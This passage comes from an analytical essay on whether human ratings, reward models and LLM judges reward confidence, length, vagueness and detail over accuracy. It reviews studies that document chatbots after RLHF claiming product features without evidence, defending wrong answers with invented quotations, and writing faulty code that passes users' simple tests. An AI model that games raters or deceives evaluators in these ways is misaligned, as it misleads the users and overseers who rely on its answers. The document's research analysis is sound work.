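The cautious instruction also changed the content of answers as well as their tone. It told the model to write as if it didn't know the subject, and refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. When someone asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin. A low score is a fair judgement of how informative that answer is. The researchers excluded refusals from their analysis of errors, but they don't say whether the 0.68 excludes them too.

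The results on factual errors are more informative. The authors checked a sample of the answers themselves to estimate the actual number of errors.

| Tone | Answers that crowdworkers marked as false | Answers that the authors marked as false | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of the authors' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

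Crowdworkers marked the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones, even though their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The authors found the fewest errors in the cautious answers and the most in the assertive ones. The cautious answers probably had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

The authors' sample was small. If it was spread evenly across the tones, they checked about 60 answers in each, and the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is only about seven answers. They also knew what the experiment was testing. But crowdworkers missed a great many errors in every tone, and the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too wide to be a result of the small sample.

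Answers don't always have to sound assertive to get high ratings. Of the five models Hosking and colleagues compared, Command 52B had the highest average overall score, although its answers sounded less assertive than other models' answers of similar quality. Llama 2, the only one they describe as trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than its quality scores would predict. They treat this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive, because the models also differed in many other ways.

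### Hedges that reflect real doubt

A better test would keep the claim the same and add a hedge only where the claim is doubtful. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) comes close, though it measured whether people accepted an AI partner's contributions, not how they rated them. In one condition, the researchers used the right answers to hedge every turn where the AI was wrong and no correct ones. Acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct turns hardly changed (79% and 74%).

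Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty were less useful. The AI hedged on 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell by about 16 points on the hedged wrong turns and by about 18 points on correct turns overall. Neither drop was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few turns. If the drops are real, the hedges made people more suspicious without helping them tell correct answers from wrong ones.

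Hedges in ordinary answers are also weak signals of whether an answer is correct. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models' hedged answers to factual questions were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2% of the time. A rater who knows nothing about the subject therefore has some reason to mark down a hedged answer. But 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge, so the rater has little reason to trust an answer just because it sounds sure. Models may hedge too rarely. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a finding by Ulmer and colleagues that models tend to favor decisiveness over expressing uncertainty.

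Even a well-placed hedge can mislead, because the uncertainty people see in hedging language varies substantially from one person to another, as *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes. If a chatbot uses "probably" to mean 80% and a reader takes it to mean 55%, the reader may check the answer elsewhere unnecessarily, and may also rate it low for sounding like a guess.

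### A shopping assistant trained for approval

If raters reward confidence, training on their ratings should produce more confident claims, whether or not the model has grounds for them. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined this in a simulated shop. A customer sees the prices of three products and asks which has a particular feature. The chatbot has a list of the products' features, but in some cases the list has no information about the feature the customer wants. An honest chatbot would then say it doesn't know.

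The researchers compared models before and after RLHF. When the feature was unspecified, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% after. Its share of honest "unknown" answers fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. Even when the list showed that the product lacked the feature, false claims to the contrary rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

Yet one kind of evasive language increased too. The researchers used another language model to look for "weasel words", defined as ambiguous phrases that avoid a firm commitment, such as "many experts say" or "may help in some cases". These rose by 26.8%, while unverified claims rose by 55.6%. A sentence can contain both. In one example, a customer wanted an OLED television, but the list of models didn't specify the screen type for two of them. The chatbot said so before training, but afterward it said that the two "could potentially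 deliver" better picture quality with deeper blacks. "Could potentially" is a hedge, but the sentence still encourages the customer to believe something the chatbot has no evidence for.

So the simulation somewhat supports the idea that training for approval increases hedging, but the hedges did not express honest doubt. They also seem to have done less harm than unverified claims. Liang and colleagues estimated how each kind of language affected the value of the simulated customer's choice, on a scale where buying an unsuitable product scores −1. After training, weasel words had no clear effect (+0.04), but unverified claims lowered the value by 0.53. True statements that misled the customer, such as by omitting a serious drawback, lowered it by 0.89.

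None of this shows directly what people reward, because no person gave the training feedback. The models came from an earlier experiment in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), where another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and compared the chatbot's replies. The results apply to people only if people would have approved of the same replies. The labels are also uncertain. People asked to identify these kinds of language barely agreed with one another, although the AI labeller matched the majority's judgment 70% to 90% of the time.

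Vague language may also come from developers wanting their chatbots to avoid taking sides, whatever raters prefer. On political questions, weasel words were the most common of the four kinds of misleading language in all five commercial and open models the researchers tested. They appeared in 83% of GPT-4o-mini's answers about political opinions and 36% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

### How catching errors changes what scores well

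Whether raters favour a specific claim or a vague one may depend on how often they notice mistakes. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a chatbot can tell the newcomer either that the desk closes at noon, which is 80% likely to be true, or that the desk keeps shorter hours at weekends. The specific claim scores −2 if it is false and the rater notices, and 1 otherwise. The vague claim always scores 0.6.

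If c is the share of false claims that raters catch, then:

average score of the specific claim = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × ((1 − c) × 1 + c × (−2)) = 1 − 0.6c

This is higher than 0.6 as long as c is below two-thirds. Vagueness wins once raters catch more than two-thirds of errors.

The newcomer's interests can differ from the ratings. Suppose a true specific claim is worth 1 to the newcomer, the vague claim is worth 0.6, and a false claim is worth −0.5 because it leads to a wasted trip. The specific claim is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 on average, so it is still the better answer. Raters who caught every error would give it an average of only 0.4, and a chatbot trained on their ratings would learn to be vague when it should be specific. Ratings therefore do reward vagueness when raters punish mistakes more heavily than the harm warrants.

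Careless raters create the opposite problem. The first three catch rates in the next table come from the tone experiment's comparison between crowdworkers and authors. The last column shows how likely a specific claim has to be to be true before it outscores the vague one.

| Share of false claims caught | Average score of the claim that is 80% likely | Probability needed to outscore the vague claim |
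|---|---|---|
| 9% (assertive answers) | 0.95 | 0% |
| 21% (no instruction) | 0.87 | 37% |
| 57% (cautious answers) | 0.66 | 77% |
| 100% | 0.40 | 87% |

For the newcomer, a specific claim is worth making only if it is at least 73% likely to be true. With a catch rate of 21%, a chatbot would score well by making claims that are more likely false than true. With a catch rate of 9%, even a claim that is certainly false would score 0.73 on average, more than the vague answer. An assertive tone would raise the score further because it makes an answer more appealing and its errors harder to notice.

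In this model, ratings are most useful to the newcomer when raters catch exactly half of false claims, because a false claim then scores −0.5 on average, which matches the harm it does to the reader. If that harm were 2, as it might be for someone who had taken a day off work to register, raters would have to catch every false claim for the ratings to reflect it.

The catch rates are rough estimates. Crowdworkers may have marked some answers as false that the authors considered true. They also had instructions to look for errors, and people who only vote for the answer they prefer probably catch fewer. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores tracked errors more closely when the same people had just checked the answers for errors, so the tasks raters do before voting can change how much accuracy affects their votes.

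Scoring rules can also penalize confident errors more than admissions of ignorance. A rubric in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives 1 out of 5 to an answer that is confident but entirely wrong and 3 to "I don't know". This reverses the usual dislike of refusals, but it helps only if the judge can tell that the confident answer is wrong. The rubric also counts both "probably" and a refusal as signs of uncertainty, although an answer with "probably" makes a claim the reader can use and a refusal does not.

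In the *RLHS* simulation, Liang and colleagues gave the judge, a simulated customer, better information about the chatbot's errors. Before rating the chatbot, the customer chose a product and found out whether it had the feature they wanted. Training on these ratings raised both satisfaction and the real value of customers' choices, whereas training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered that value. In one test, the model trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two products had 8K resolution, when neither did. The model trained on the later ratings said that none of the products had it.

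## Models that learn from ratings or stand in for raters

Developers can't ask a person to rate every answer a chatbot writes during training, so they use a reward model to predict the ratings. To test the finished chatbot, they often use an LLM judge, a language model that reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. Both can have stronger preferences than the human raters they replace, or different ones.

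### How training can magnify a weak preference

Suppose 56 of 100 raters choose library answer B, the padded one, over A. A reward model based on the Bradley-Terry formula can reproduce that split by scoring B higher by ln(56/44), or about 0.24. Anyone who then picks the higher-scoring answer will get B every time, though 44 of the raters preferred A.

In RLHF, developers usually temper the push for high scores with a penalty for drifting too far from the way the chatbot wrote before. If β is the strength of that penalty, training that reached its mathematical optimum would end at:

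new odds of B over A = old odds × e^(score gap / β)

If the old odds are even and β is 1, the chatbot will write B 56% of the time, which matches the votes. If β is 0.04, a value from one of the experiments below, the exponent is 6 and the odds are about 400 to 1 in favor of B. Training usually stops before the optimum, but it shifts the odds in the same direction, so a preference held by 56 raters in 100 can determine what nearly every user gets.

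The chatbot can also produce answers longer than any the raters saw. Raters who compared 20-word answers with 60-word answers did not judge 300-word ones, but a reward model that has learned to favour length may score those even higher.

### How much of the reward came from length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured this effect with small language models and three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer was the one with more upvotes on a technical forum. RLCD used no raters. A program generated its better and worse answers by changing the prompt, for example by asking for unhelpful output.

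RLHF made the answers longer and raised their rewards. To find out how much of the gain depended on length, the researchers grouped answers from before and after training by length, in 20-token ranges. They calculated how much the average reward rose within each group, then averaged these increases, giving more weight to groups with more answers. If training had only made answers longer, the result would be zero.

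| Dataset | Average tokens before and after | Share of reward gain independent of length | Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63.1% | 0.67 |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 59.6% | 0.55 |

The 2% figure is somewhat unreliable because few groups contained WebGPT answers from both before and after training. With a stronger penalty for drifting, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%. On Stack, answers were already close to the length limit before training, so making them longer could help less.

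These results also don't show that the extra words were padding. Like style control, comparing answers of equal length can hide a reward for added facts. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may reflect informativeness.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content entirely:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

On WebGPT, where the target length was 156 tokens, the model trained with this formula beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, and the model trained with the learned reward did so in 58%. On the other two datasets, the formula did slightly better than the learned reward (59% against 58% on Stack, and 64% against 63% on RLCD).

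However, the judges in these comparisons were simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, not people, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these annotators may themselves favour long answers. A reward model trained on ratings did hardly better than a length formula with these annotators, but the experiment doesn't show what people would have chosen.

Length alone doesn't explain the formula's success either. On WebGPT, the model trained with it averaged only 118 tokens, about half as many as the model trained with the learned reward. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer answers, averaging 141 tokens, but they won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Its answers may have become more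 informative, but nobody counted the facts in them.

The researchers traced most of the growth in length to the reward models. The WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length. If both are roughly normally distributed, the model would choose the longer of two answers about 76% of the time, while people did so 55.7% of the time. The reward models learned little from most of the training pairs, and their most confident predictions tended to favor longer answers, even when those predictions were wrong.

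Training on ratings doesn't have to make answers longer. When the researchers balanced the Stack data so that preferred answers were no longer than rejected ones overall, the resulting chatbot averaged 148 tokens per answer, fewer than before training, and beat the ordinary RLHF model in 57% of simulated comparisons. Balancing worked less well elsewhere. It reduced the WebGPT reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, and left RLCD's correlation with length at 0.62.

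### Slightly longer favourites, much longer answers

A more recent dataset shows an even bigger jump. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 human comparisons. They trained one reward model on the English and programming questions and another on questions in other languages, then used each to train the same chatbot, Llama 3.3 70B.

| Data behind the reward model | Extra length of preferred answers | Change in the chatbot's answer length |
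|---|---|---|
| English and programming | 9% to 19% | +238% to +279% |
| Other languages | 4% | −5% to 0% |

Training with the English reward model made the chatbot's answers 3.4 to 3.8 times as long, far longer than the answers in the reward model's training data. Comparing the two reward models isn't entirely fair, because the chatbot trained for 430 steps with the English one and only 90 with the other. The two datasets also had different annotators and questions.

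In one example, a user asks for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music in plain text. The chatbot trained with the English reward model adds a guide to the notation, an explanation of the tune, a list of software and tips for composing. Wang and colleagues suggest that a beginner might find these additions useful and other readers can skip them. That is plausible, but they didn't test whether readers learned more. The chatbot's average score on one benchmark judged by GPT-4-Turbo rose from 8.29 to 9.24.

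The English reward model was also more likely to choose a wrong answer when it was longer than the correct one. In a test that paired correct answers with subtly wrong ones, it chose the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong one was longer. The other reward model's accuracy fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%.

### Reward models on rewritten answers

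Reward models and people judged the same pairs of controlled rewrites, so their choices can be compared directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the added features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices, but a slightly negative average correlation with people's choices. The four reward models in the study disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness.

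The reward models' preference ran in the opposite direction from people's, so it isn't simply a weak human preference made stronger. The models probably learned to treat jargon as a sign of expertise, and then rewarded it even when the expertise was missing. Vagueness is harder to explain this way, because it correlated with the training labels about as much as with people's choices in the experiment. The reward models may have learned to favour answers that mention many aspects of a subject, as vague overviews do.

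Some of these preferences may not have come from people. The reward models were trained on the Skywork collection, and Wang and colleagues point out that it combines datasets labelled by people with others labelled by language models.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by training them on extra pairs in which the answer with the added feature was marked as worse. The models' overall disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, mainly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon, but it rose slightly for structure and flattery.

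Corrections for length can also go too far. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each model compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of either 171 or 477 words. An unbiased model should pick the correct answer equally often at both lengths. An older model favoured the long correct answers, but several newer ones, trained on data chosen to remove the preference for length, picked the correct answer less often when it was long. Training a chatbot with such a reward model can make its answers shorter but less accurate.

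All five reward models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it followed "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding the phrase to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. In PRISM, by contrast, cautious wording had almost no effect on people's ratings, so a reward model's lower scores for hedged answers are poor evidence that people dislike hedging.

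Fein and colleagues reduced this bias without retraining. They compared the models' internal activity on hedged and plain answers, found the direction in which it differed, and removed that component before the models calculated a score. The models then tended to prefer hedged answers when they had ranked the plain answers wrongly, and plain answers when that ranking had been correct.

### Desirability and information mass

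An LLM judge's preferences can come from its general training or its instructions as well as from human ratings. In the rewriting experiment, LLM judges chose the more flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Using the judges' choices to estimate people's preferences would have badly overestimated how much people like flattery.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, proposed that judges don't reward length as such. They divided an answer's quality into desirability, the probability that a judge will accept the answer, and information mass, the amount of information in it. Desirability depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and politeness, and is supposed to be independent of length. Information mass usually grows with length.

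To measure information mass, they turn each question and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate how these numbers vary across the set. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the variation that lie in different directions, then:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

information mass = entropy of questions and answers together − entropy of questions alone

Entropy is zero if all the variation lies in one direction, and rises as the variation spreads over more directions. It is closer to a measure of semantic richness than to one of informativeness, because it doesn't account for whether a statement is true or needed.

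Hu and colleagues tested each part separately, using GPT-4 to write and judge the answers. To test desirability, they prompted it for answers that were biased, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated detail, and regenerated them until their information mass closely matched that of ordinary answers. These answers lost most comparisons with ordinary ones. Ordinary answers repeated three times also lost most comparisons, which suggests that extra length without new content didn't help an answer win.

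The test of information mass used prompts that asked for concise or detailed answers. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, the concise answers won 16% of comparisons with ordinary ones, and the detailed answers won 66%. But the detailed answers were also longer, averaging 488 words, compared with 373 for ordinary answers and 112 for concise ones. The results fit the theory, but they can't distinguish a preference for information from a preference for longer answers that don't repeat themselves.

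A single prompt asking for relevant, logical and "richly detailed" answers raised the rate at which the judge preferred GPT-4's answers to its ordinary ones from 50% to 70%. One developer's instructions could therefore considerably change a ranking based on this judge without adding to the model's knowledge.

### Two ways to control a judge for length

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* corrects for length after the judge has chosen. Like style control on Arena, it uses a regression to separate the effect of length from everything else. In outline:

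chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^−(q + ℓ))

Here ℓ depends on the difference in length between the two answers, and q covers the other influences. A computer estimates both from the judge's choices, then sets ℓ to zero:

length-controlled win rate = average of 1 / (1 + e^−q)

If q is 0 and ℓ is 0.7 for every question, the ordinary win rate is 67% and the length-controlled one is 50%.

Hu and colleagues instead match lengths before the judge sees the answers. Their version, AdapAlpaca, has five sets of reference answers, each covering a 200-word range of lengths. It compares a 150-word answer with a reference of up to 200 words, and a 450-word answer with a reference of 400 to 600 words. They also had 25 technology professionals and researchers judge the answers both ways.

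| GPT-4's instructions | People's win rate, ordinary references | Length-controlled win rate (LLM judge) | People's win rate, matched references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

Hu and colleagues compare the second and third columns and conclude from the large gaps that the length-controlled rate is unreliable. But this rate is meant to estimate preferences between equally long answers, so the last column is a fairer comparison. With that column, the gaps are about 6, 2 and 10 points instead of 24, 7 and 17. The last gap is still large, and the correction probably removed some credit for content that people valued.

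People's choices showed a similar pattern to the judge's. Matching the references by length moved each win rate about halfway to 50%, so length, or the content that came with it, seems to have mattered to people too. The remaining gap may also partly depend on length, because two answers in the same length range can still differ by almost 200 words. These people liked detailed answers more than the judges in the rewriting experiment liked lengthened ones, perhaps because GPT-4 wrote the detailed answers from scratch and so had more freedom to add useful content.

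The AdapAlpaca results are also more favourable to training on ratings than the WebGPT result. Hu and colleagues tested models before and after direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. The largest model's win rate rose by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 7.0 points when answer lengths were matched. Longer answers therefore seem to account for only a small part of its improvement, at least when GPT-4 is the judge.

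### When the more detailed answer is wrong

Some model judges give too much credit for detail. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that judge answers to questions about images. In one example, a user asks for the name of a park in a photograph. One answer correctly says that the name isn't visible, and the other invents a name and claims it is carved on a bench. The judge chooses the invented name, although the same model answers correctly when asked the question directly.

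Zou and colleagues call this informativeness bias. They define informativeness as how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding facts, explanations or examples, whether or not these are true. A false park name therefore counts as informative. If a benchmark rewards this kind of detail, a chatbot can improve its score by guessing.

To measure the bias, they had GPT-4o read each pair of answers without the image and pick the more informative one. They then compared the judges' accuracy when people had preferred that answer with their accuracy when people had preferred the other:

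bias = accuracy when people chose the more informative answer − accuracy when they chose the less informative one

On one benchmark, GPT-4o as a judge agreed with people 59.0 percentage points more often when they had chosen the more informative answer than when they hadn't. Given its overall accuracy of 66.5%, it agreed about 85% of the time in the first case and about 26% in the second. Removing the image reduced its overall accuracy by only one point. Making the answers equally long reduced the bias to 44.6 points, so length explains only part of it.

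The judges' instructions may explain another part, because common prompts for this task list depth and detail as criteria alongside accuracy. Zou and colleagues also assume that people who chose the less informative answer did so because it was correct, but some may have wanted a shorter answer.

Human raters could have the same bias, but this method can't detect it because it treats their choices as correct by definition, which sets their measured bias to zero. On this benchmark, people chose the more informative answer in about 68% of pairs. Perhaps that answer was usually also correct, or perhaps people were sometimes persuaded by false detail too.

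The researchers had the judge first correct the errors in both answers, then compare each original with the corrected version. This reduced the bias by up to 17% and raised accuracy by up to 9.8%.

### Training models to be brief

Reward models often encourage long answers, but developers can also penalise length directly. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, from October 2026, tested what such a penalty does to a small model's grammar. The model had to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. Its reward was:

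reward = 1 if the sentence is correct and well formed, otherwise 0 − λ × number of tokens

Most of the training sentences had a shorter and a longer form with the same meaning, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". Human writers use both and tend to keep "that" when the next words are hard to predict. With λ at 0.01, leaving out "that" gained only a hundredth of the reward for a correct sentence. Yet without a penalty for drifting, the model left it out more than 98% of the time in the constructions it was trained on.

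The formula for magnified preferences applies here too. If the model is equally likely to use either form at the start, and the forms differ by one token, a drift penalty of 0.04 should limit the probability of the short form at the optimum to about 56% when λ is 0.01 and about 92% when λ is 0.1. In the experiment, the drift penalty slowed the shift towards short forms.

The model also began to leave out "that" in constructions that weren't in the training data, such as "sure that" and "so that". Of four less closely related constructions, only one changed, from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof", and only when the model was trained without the drift penalty.

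The researchers didn't test whether people found the shorter sentences harder to understand. Their argument that people might relies on earlier research linking features such as long chains of nouns and relative clauses without "that" to greater reading effort. They also found that most of the recent commercial and open models they examined used such features more often than paraphrases of the models' own text did. This fits the idea that pressure for brevity affects the models' style, but the researchers couldn't observe how companies had trained them. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, so the trend is reversible.

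Leaving out the word "that" removes no facts, so a nugget score would stay the same and the number of facts per word would rise. Only a comprehension test would detect any loss in readers' understanding.

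## Whether highly rated answers leave people better informed

Some researchers have collected both ratings and later results, such as test scores, solved problems or purchases, from the same people. In most of these studies, the ratings were only weakly related to the results. In one, they were related for one chatbot but not for another. These studies are the closest existing evidence on whether readers learn from answers they like, although several measured success at a task instead of knowledge.

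### What readers understood

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, studied summaries that explain medical research to the public. They took 50 research abstracts, each with a plain summary written by a person, and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each. For each summary they read, 150 crowdworkers with no medical training answered three multiple-choice questions about the medical study's motivation, methods and results, and rated the text from 1 to 5 on several qualities.

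The human and AI summaries got similar ratings, but people who read the human ones answered significantly more questions correctly. The AI summaries were longer and scored better on standard readability formulas, so neither length nor readability scores reliably indicated how well people understood the text. The versions did not differ significantly in a separate memory test. Llama 3 wrote the questions, and if it worked from the human summaries, they may have had an unfair advantage.

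The ratings were weakly related to comprehension. Among 459 responses that passed strict quality checks, a rating one standard deviation higher went with 3.7 to 4.8 percentage points more correct answers, depending on which quality workers rated. With three questions per summary, that is one extra correct answer for every seven to nine summaries. The quiz itself may explain part of this association, because workers rated simplicity and coherence just after answering the questions, and a hard quiz could have lowered their ratings. QAEval, a program that checks whether a summary contains the answers to questions about a reference text, predicted comprehension about as well as the ratings did.

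*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 American adults without medical training. Each person read expert-written summaries of three abstracts. For three other abstracts, they questioned a chatbot and then read an AI summary tailored to their questions. On average, people scored higher on comprehension with the tailored format (9.83 versus 9.03) and rated it higher on all nine qualities, including informativeness (4.38 versus 4.21). But the people who gave higher ratings didn't understand more than the others, as no correlation between ratings and comprehension was stronger than 0.08.

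These two results are compatible. The correlation appears to compare different people, who may use the rating scale differently. A generous reader may give everything a 5, while a strict reader who understood everything gives 3s. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether a given person rates a text higher when they have understood it better. Fifty people are also too few to rule out a true correlation as high as about 0.35.

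Short tests make any such link look weaker than it is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of test)

If the ratings and the measure of understanding each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.4 will appear as 0.2. So weak correlations in these studies are poor evidence that ratings and understanding are unrelated.

The gain in comprehension is also hard to attribute to the tailored summaries themselves. Everyone read the expert-written summaries first, so practice may have helped them understand the tailored ones. They could also have learned from the chatbot before they saw its summary.

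Readers also thought the tailored summaries were more faithful to the research (4.28 against 4.05), but they may not have been. In a separate test without readers, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a reader's profile. Its summaries then covered 56% of that reader's questions, up from 43%, but an automatic check could verify only 51% of its added explanations, down from 64%. A text can become more relevant but less reliable, and a reader would easily notice only the added relevance.

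### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

A longer answer can make people more confident in it without helping them judge whether it is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They scored these judgements by the chance that a person would be more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored about 0.59 to 0.60 with the models' ordinary explanations, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78.

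In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. The longest versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest had nine, and might just state that the model was sure of its answer. People were more confident when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the short statements.

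Someone who is surer that an answer is right will probably rate it higher, so length could raise ratings in this way without making readers better informed. But being confident in an answer isn't the same as preferring it, and the long explanations may have taught people something about the subject, which nobody tested.

Steyvers and colleagues selected the responses whose stated confidence happened to match the model's internal probability, and found that people were better at spotting wrong answers among them. But people's own answers to the questions didn't improve. Readers who see an accurate "I am not sure" can tell that an answer may be wrong, but if they don't know the subject, they still don't have a better answer to choose.

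Whether an explanation that people find helpful leaves them better informed also depends on what it contains. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people who found a model's written reasoning helpful tended to conclude that its answer was correct. People found explanations that gave both sides helpful in 72.4% of cases. In those cases, they correctly judged whether the model's answer was right 64.0% of the time, more often than with any other format they found helpful.

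LLM judges can also overrate long explanations. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) studied how people learn a strategy. The explanations that LLM judges rated highly were long and well structured, but people who read them learned no more than people who worked alone. Experts' short explanations, which focused on the main rule, helped learners who had started out strong. These comparisons were exploratory, and the ratings came from models, so they show little about what the learners preferred.

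### Wrong answers that look right

If people approve of answers that merely look right, training a model on their approval could make its errors harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about long stories and with programming problems. Thirty-five experienced readers could consult the story and had three minutes to decide whether a model had chosen the correct answer from two options. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

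After RLHF, the share of the models' output that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the models were hardly more accurate. The evaluators also became worse at judging the output.

| Task | Judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong output accepted as right, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
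| Stories, reward model trained for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the second row, the readers ended up doing worse than chance. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented quotations and more consistent arguments, and their faulty programs often passed the simple tests the students wrote.

However, the training had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the model saw only a short extract of each story. For about 86% to 88% of the questions, the extract didn't contain enough information to identify the right answer. The reward model saw none of the story, which the original study's first author told them was because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen all of it either. The model could therefore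 learn to sound right but had little basis for learning which answers were correct. When they repeated the training that used Arena votes, this time with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

The critics didn't repeat the human evaluation. Its results still show that careful, paid readers can accept most of the wrong answers they see if the arguments are persuasive, even with the text in front of them. The results are much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models persuasive in this way, because developers normally give a model the information it needs to answer.

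### Plans that people chose and plans that worked

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct comparison of preference with results. It describes a test of step-by-step plans on a website called Planorama, where 126 users tackled 300 maths and trivia questions that each took several steps to solve. Language models wrote two plans for every question, without revealing any answers. Users first chose the plan they thought would help them solve the question more quickly and accurately, or called a tie. The site then gave them one of the two plans at random, regardless of their choice. They had three minutes to work on the question, with a calculator for maths and a web search for trivia. In total, users made 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan.

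Nobody could try both plans for a question, because they would know the answer the second time. A plan might therefore look good only because skilled people happened to get it. To allow for this, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of a task together:

chance of a correct first answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−g × (skill − difficulty)))

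Here g is how sharply the task separates skilled people from unskilled ones. A related formula covers the time successful users took. Each plan for a question has its own difficulty, and the plan with the lower difficulty is more helpful.

The plan that most users preferred was the more helpful one for 52.0% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, where guessing would give 50%. Across all 300 questions, the figure was about 54%, with a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 59%. No other predictor did much better. GPT-4o as a judge scored 58.7% in maths and 56.3% in trivia, and six reward models scored between 51% and 60%. The highest score, 62.7% in trivia, came from having GPT-4o carry out the plans and picking the one that worked better for it.

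The true link may be somewhat stronger, because only about seven people tried each plan and some of the "more helpful" labels must be wrong. If the labels were right for three-quarters of the pairs, users would have picked the truly better plan about 58% of the time. But Balepur and colleagues also made a comparison that doesn't depend on the labels. The site assigned plans at random, so some people got the plan they had chosen and others got the one they had rejected. The two groups were about equally fast and accurate, so people's choices were evidently a poor guide to which plan would help them.

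Users preferred short plans, which counts against the idea that people always favour length. A plan with one more step than its rival got a smaller share of the votes, by about 12 percentage points in maths and 8 in trivia. This preference was partly justified in trivia, where shorter plans worked better, but in maths length had no clear connection with success. The model judges favoured plans with more steps in trivia. Users may have preferred short plans because they had to carry out each step under time pressure, whereas an extra sentence in an answer takes only a moment to read.

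For 129 of the questions, most users preferred the less helpful plan, and the researchers read all of these pairs. In one question, users had to work out how many three-pointers a basketball player averaged per game, given her total points over 15 games and her free throws and two-point shots per game. Most preferred a plan that used totals for all 15 games and divided at the end over one that worked out the points per game first. Both plans are correct, but everyone who used the per-game plan got the right answer on the first attempt, compared with 30% of those who used the more popular one. In a trivia question, the popular plan required a single search that led to an irrelevant page, which users could hardly have predicted by reading the plan.

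The researchers also examined 100 failed attempts by users and by GPT-4o on the least helpful plans. Most failed because the user or model carried out a correct step badly. Planorama therefore measures how usable instructions are more than how much true information they contain. Two equally informative plans could differ greatly in how often people make mistakes following them.

### Shoppers before and after the outcome

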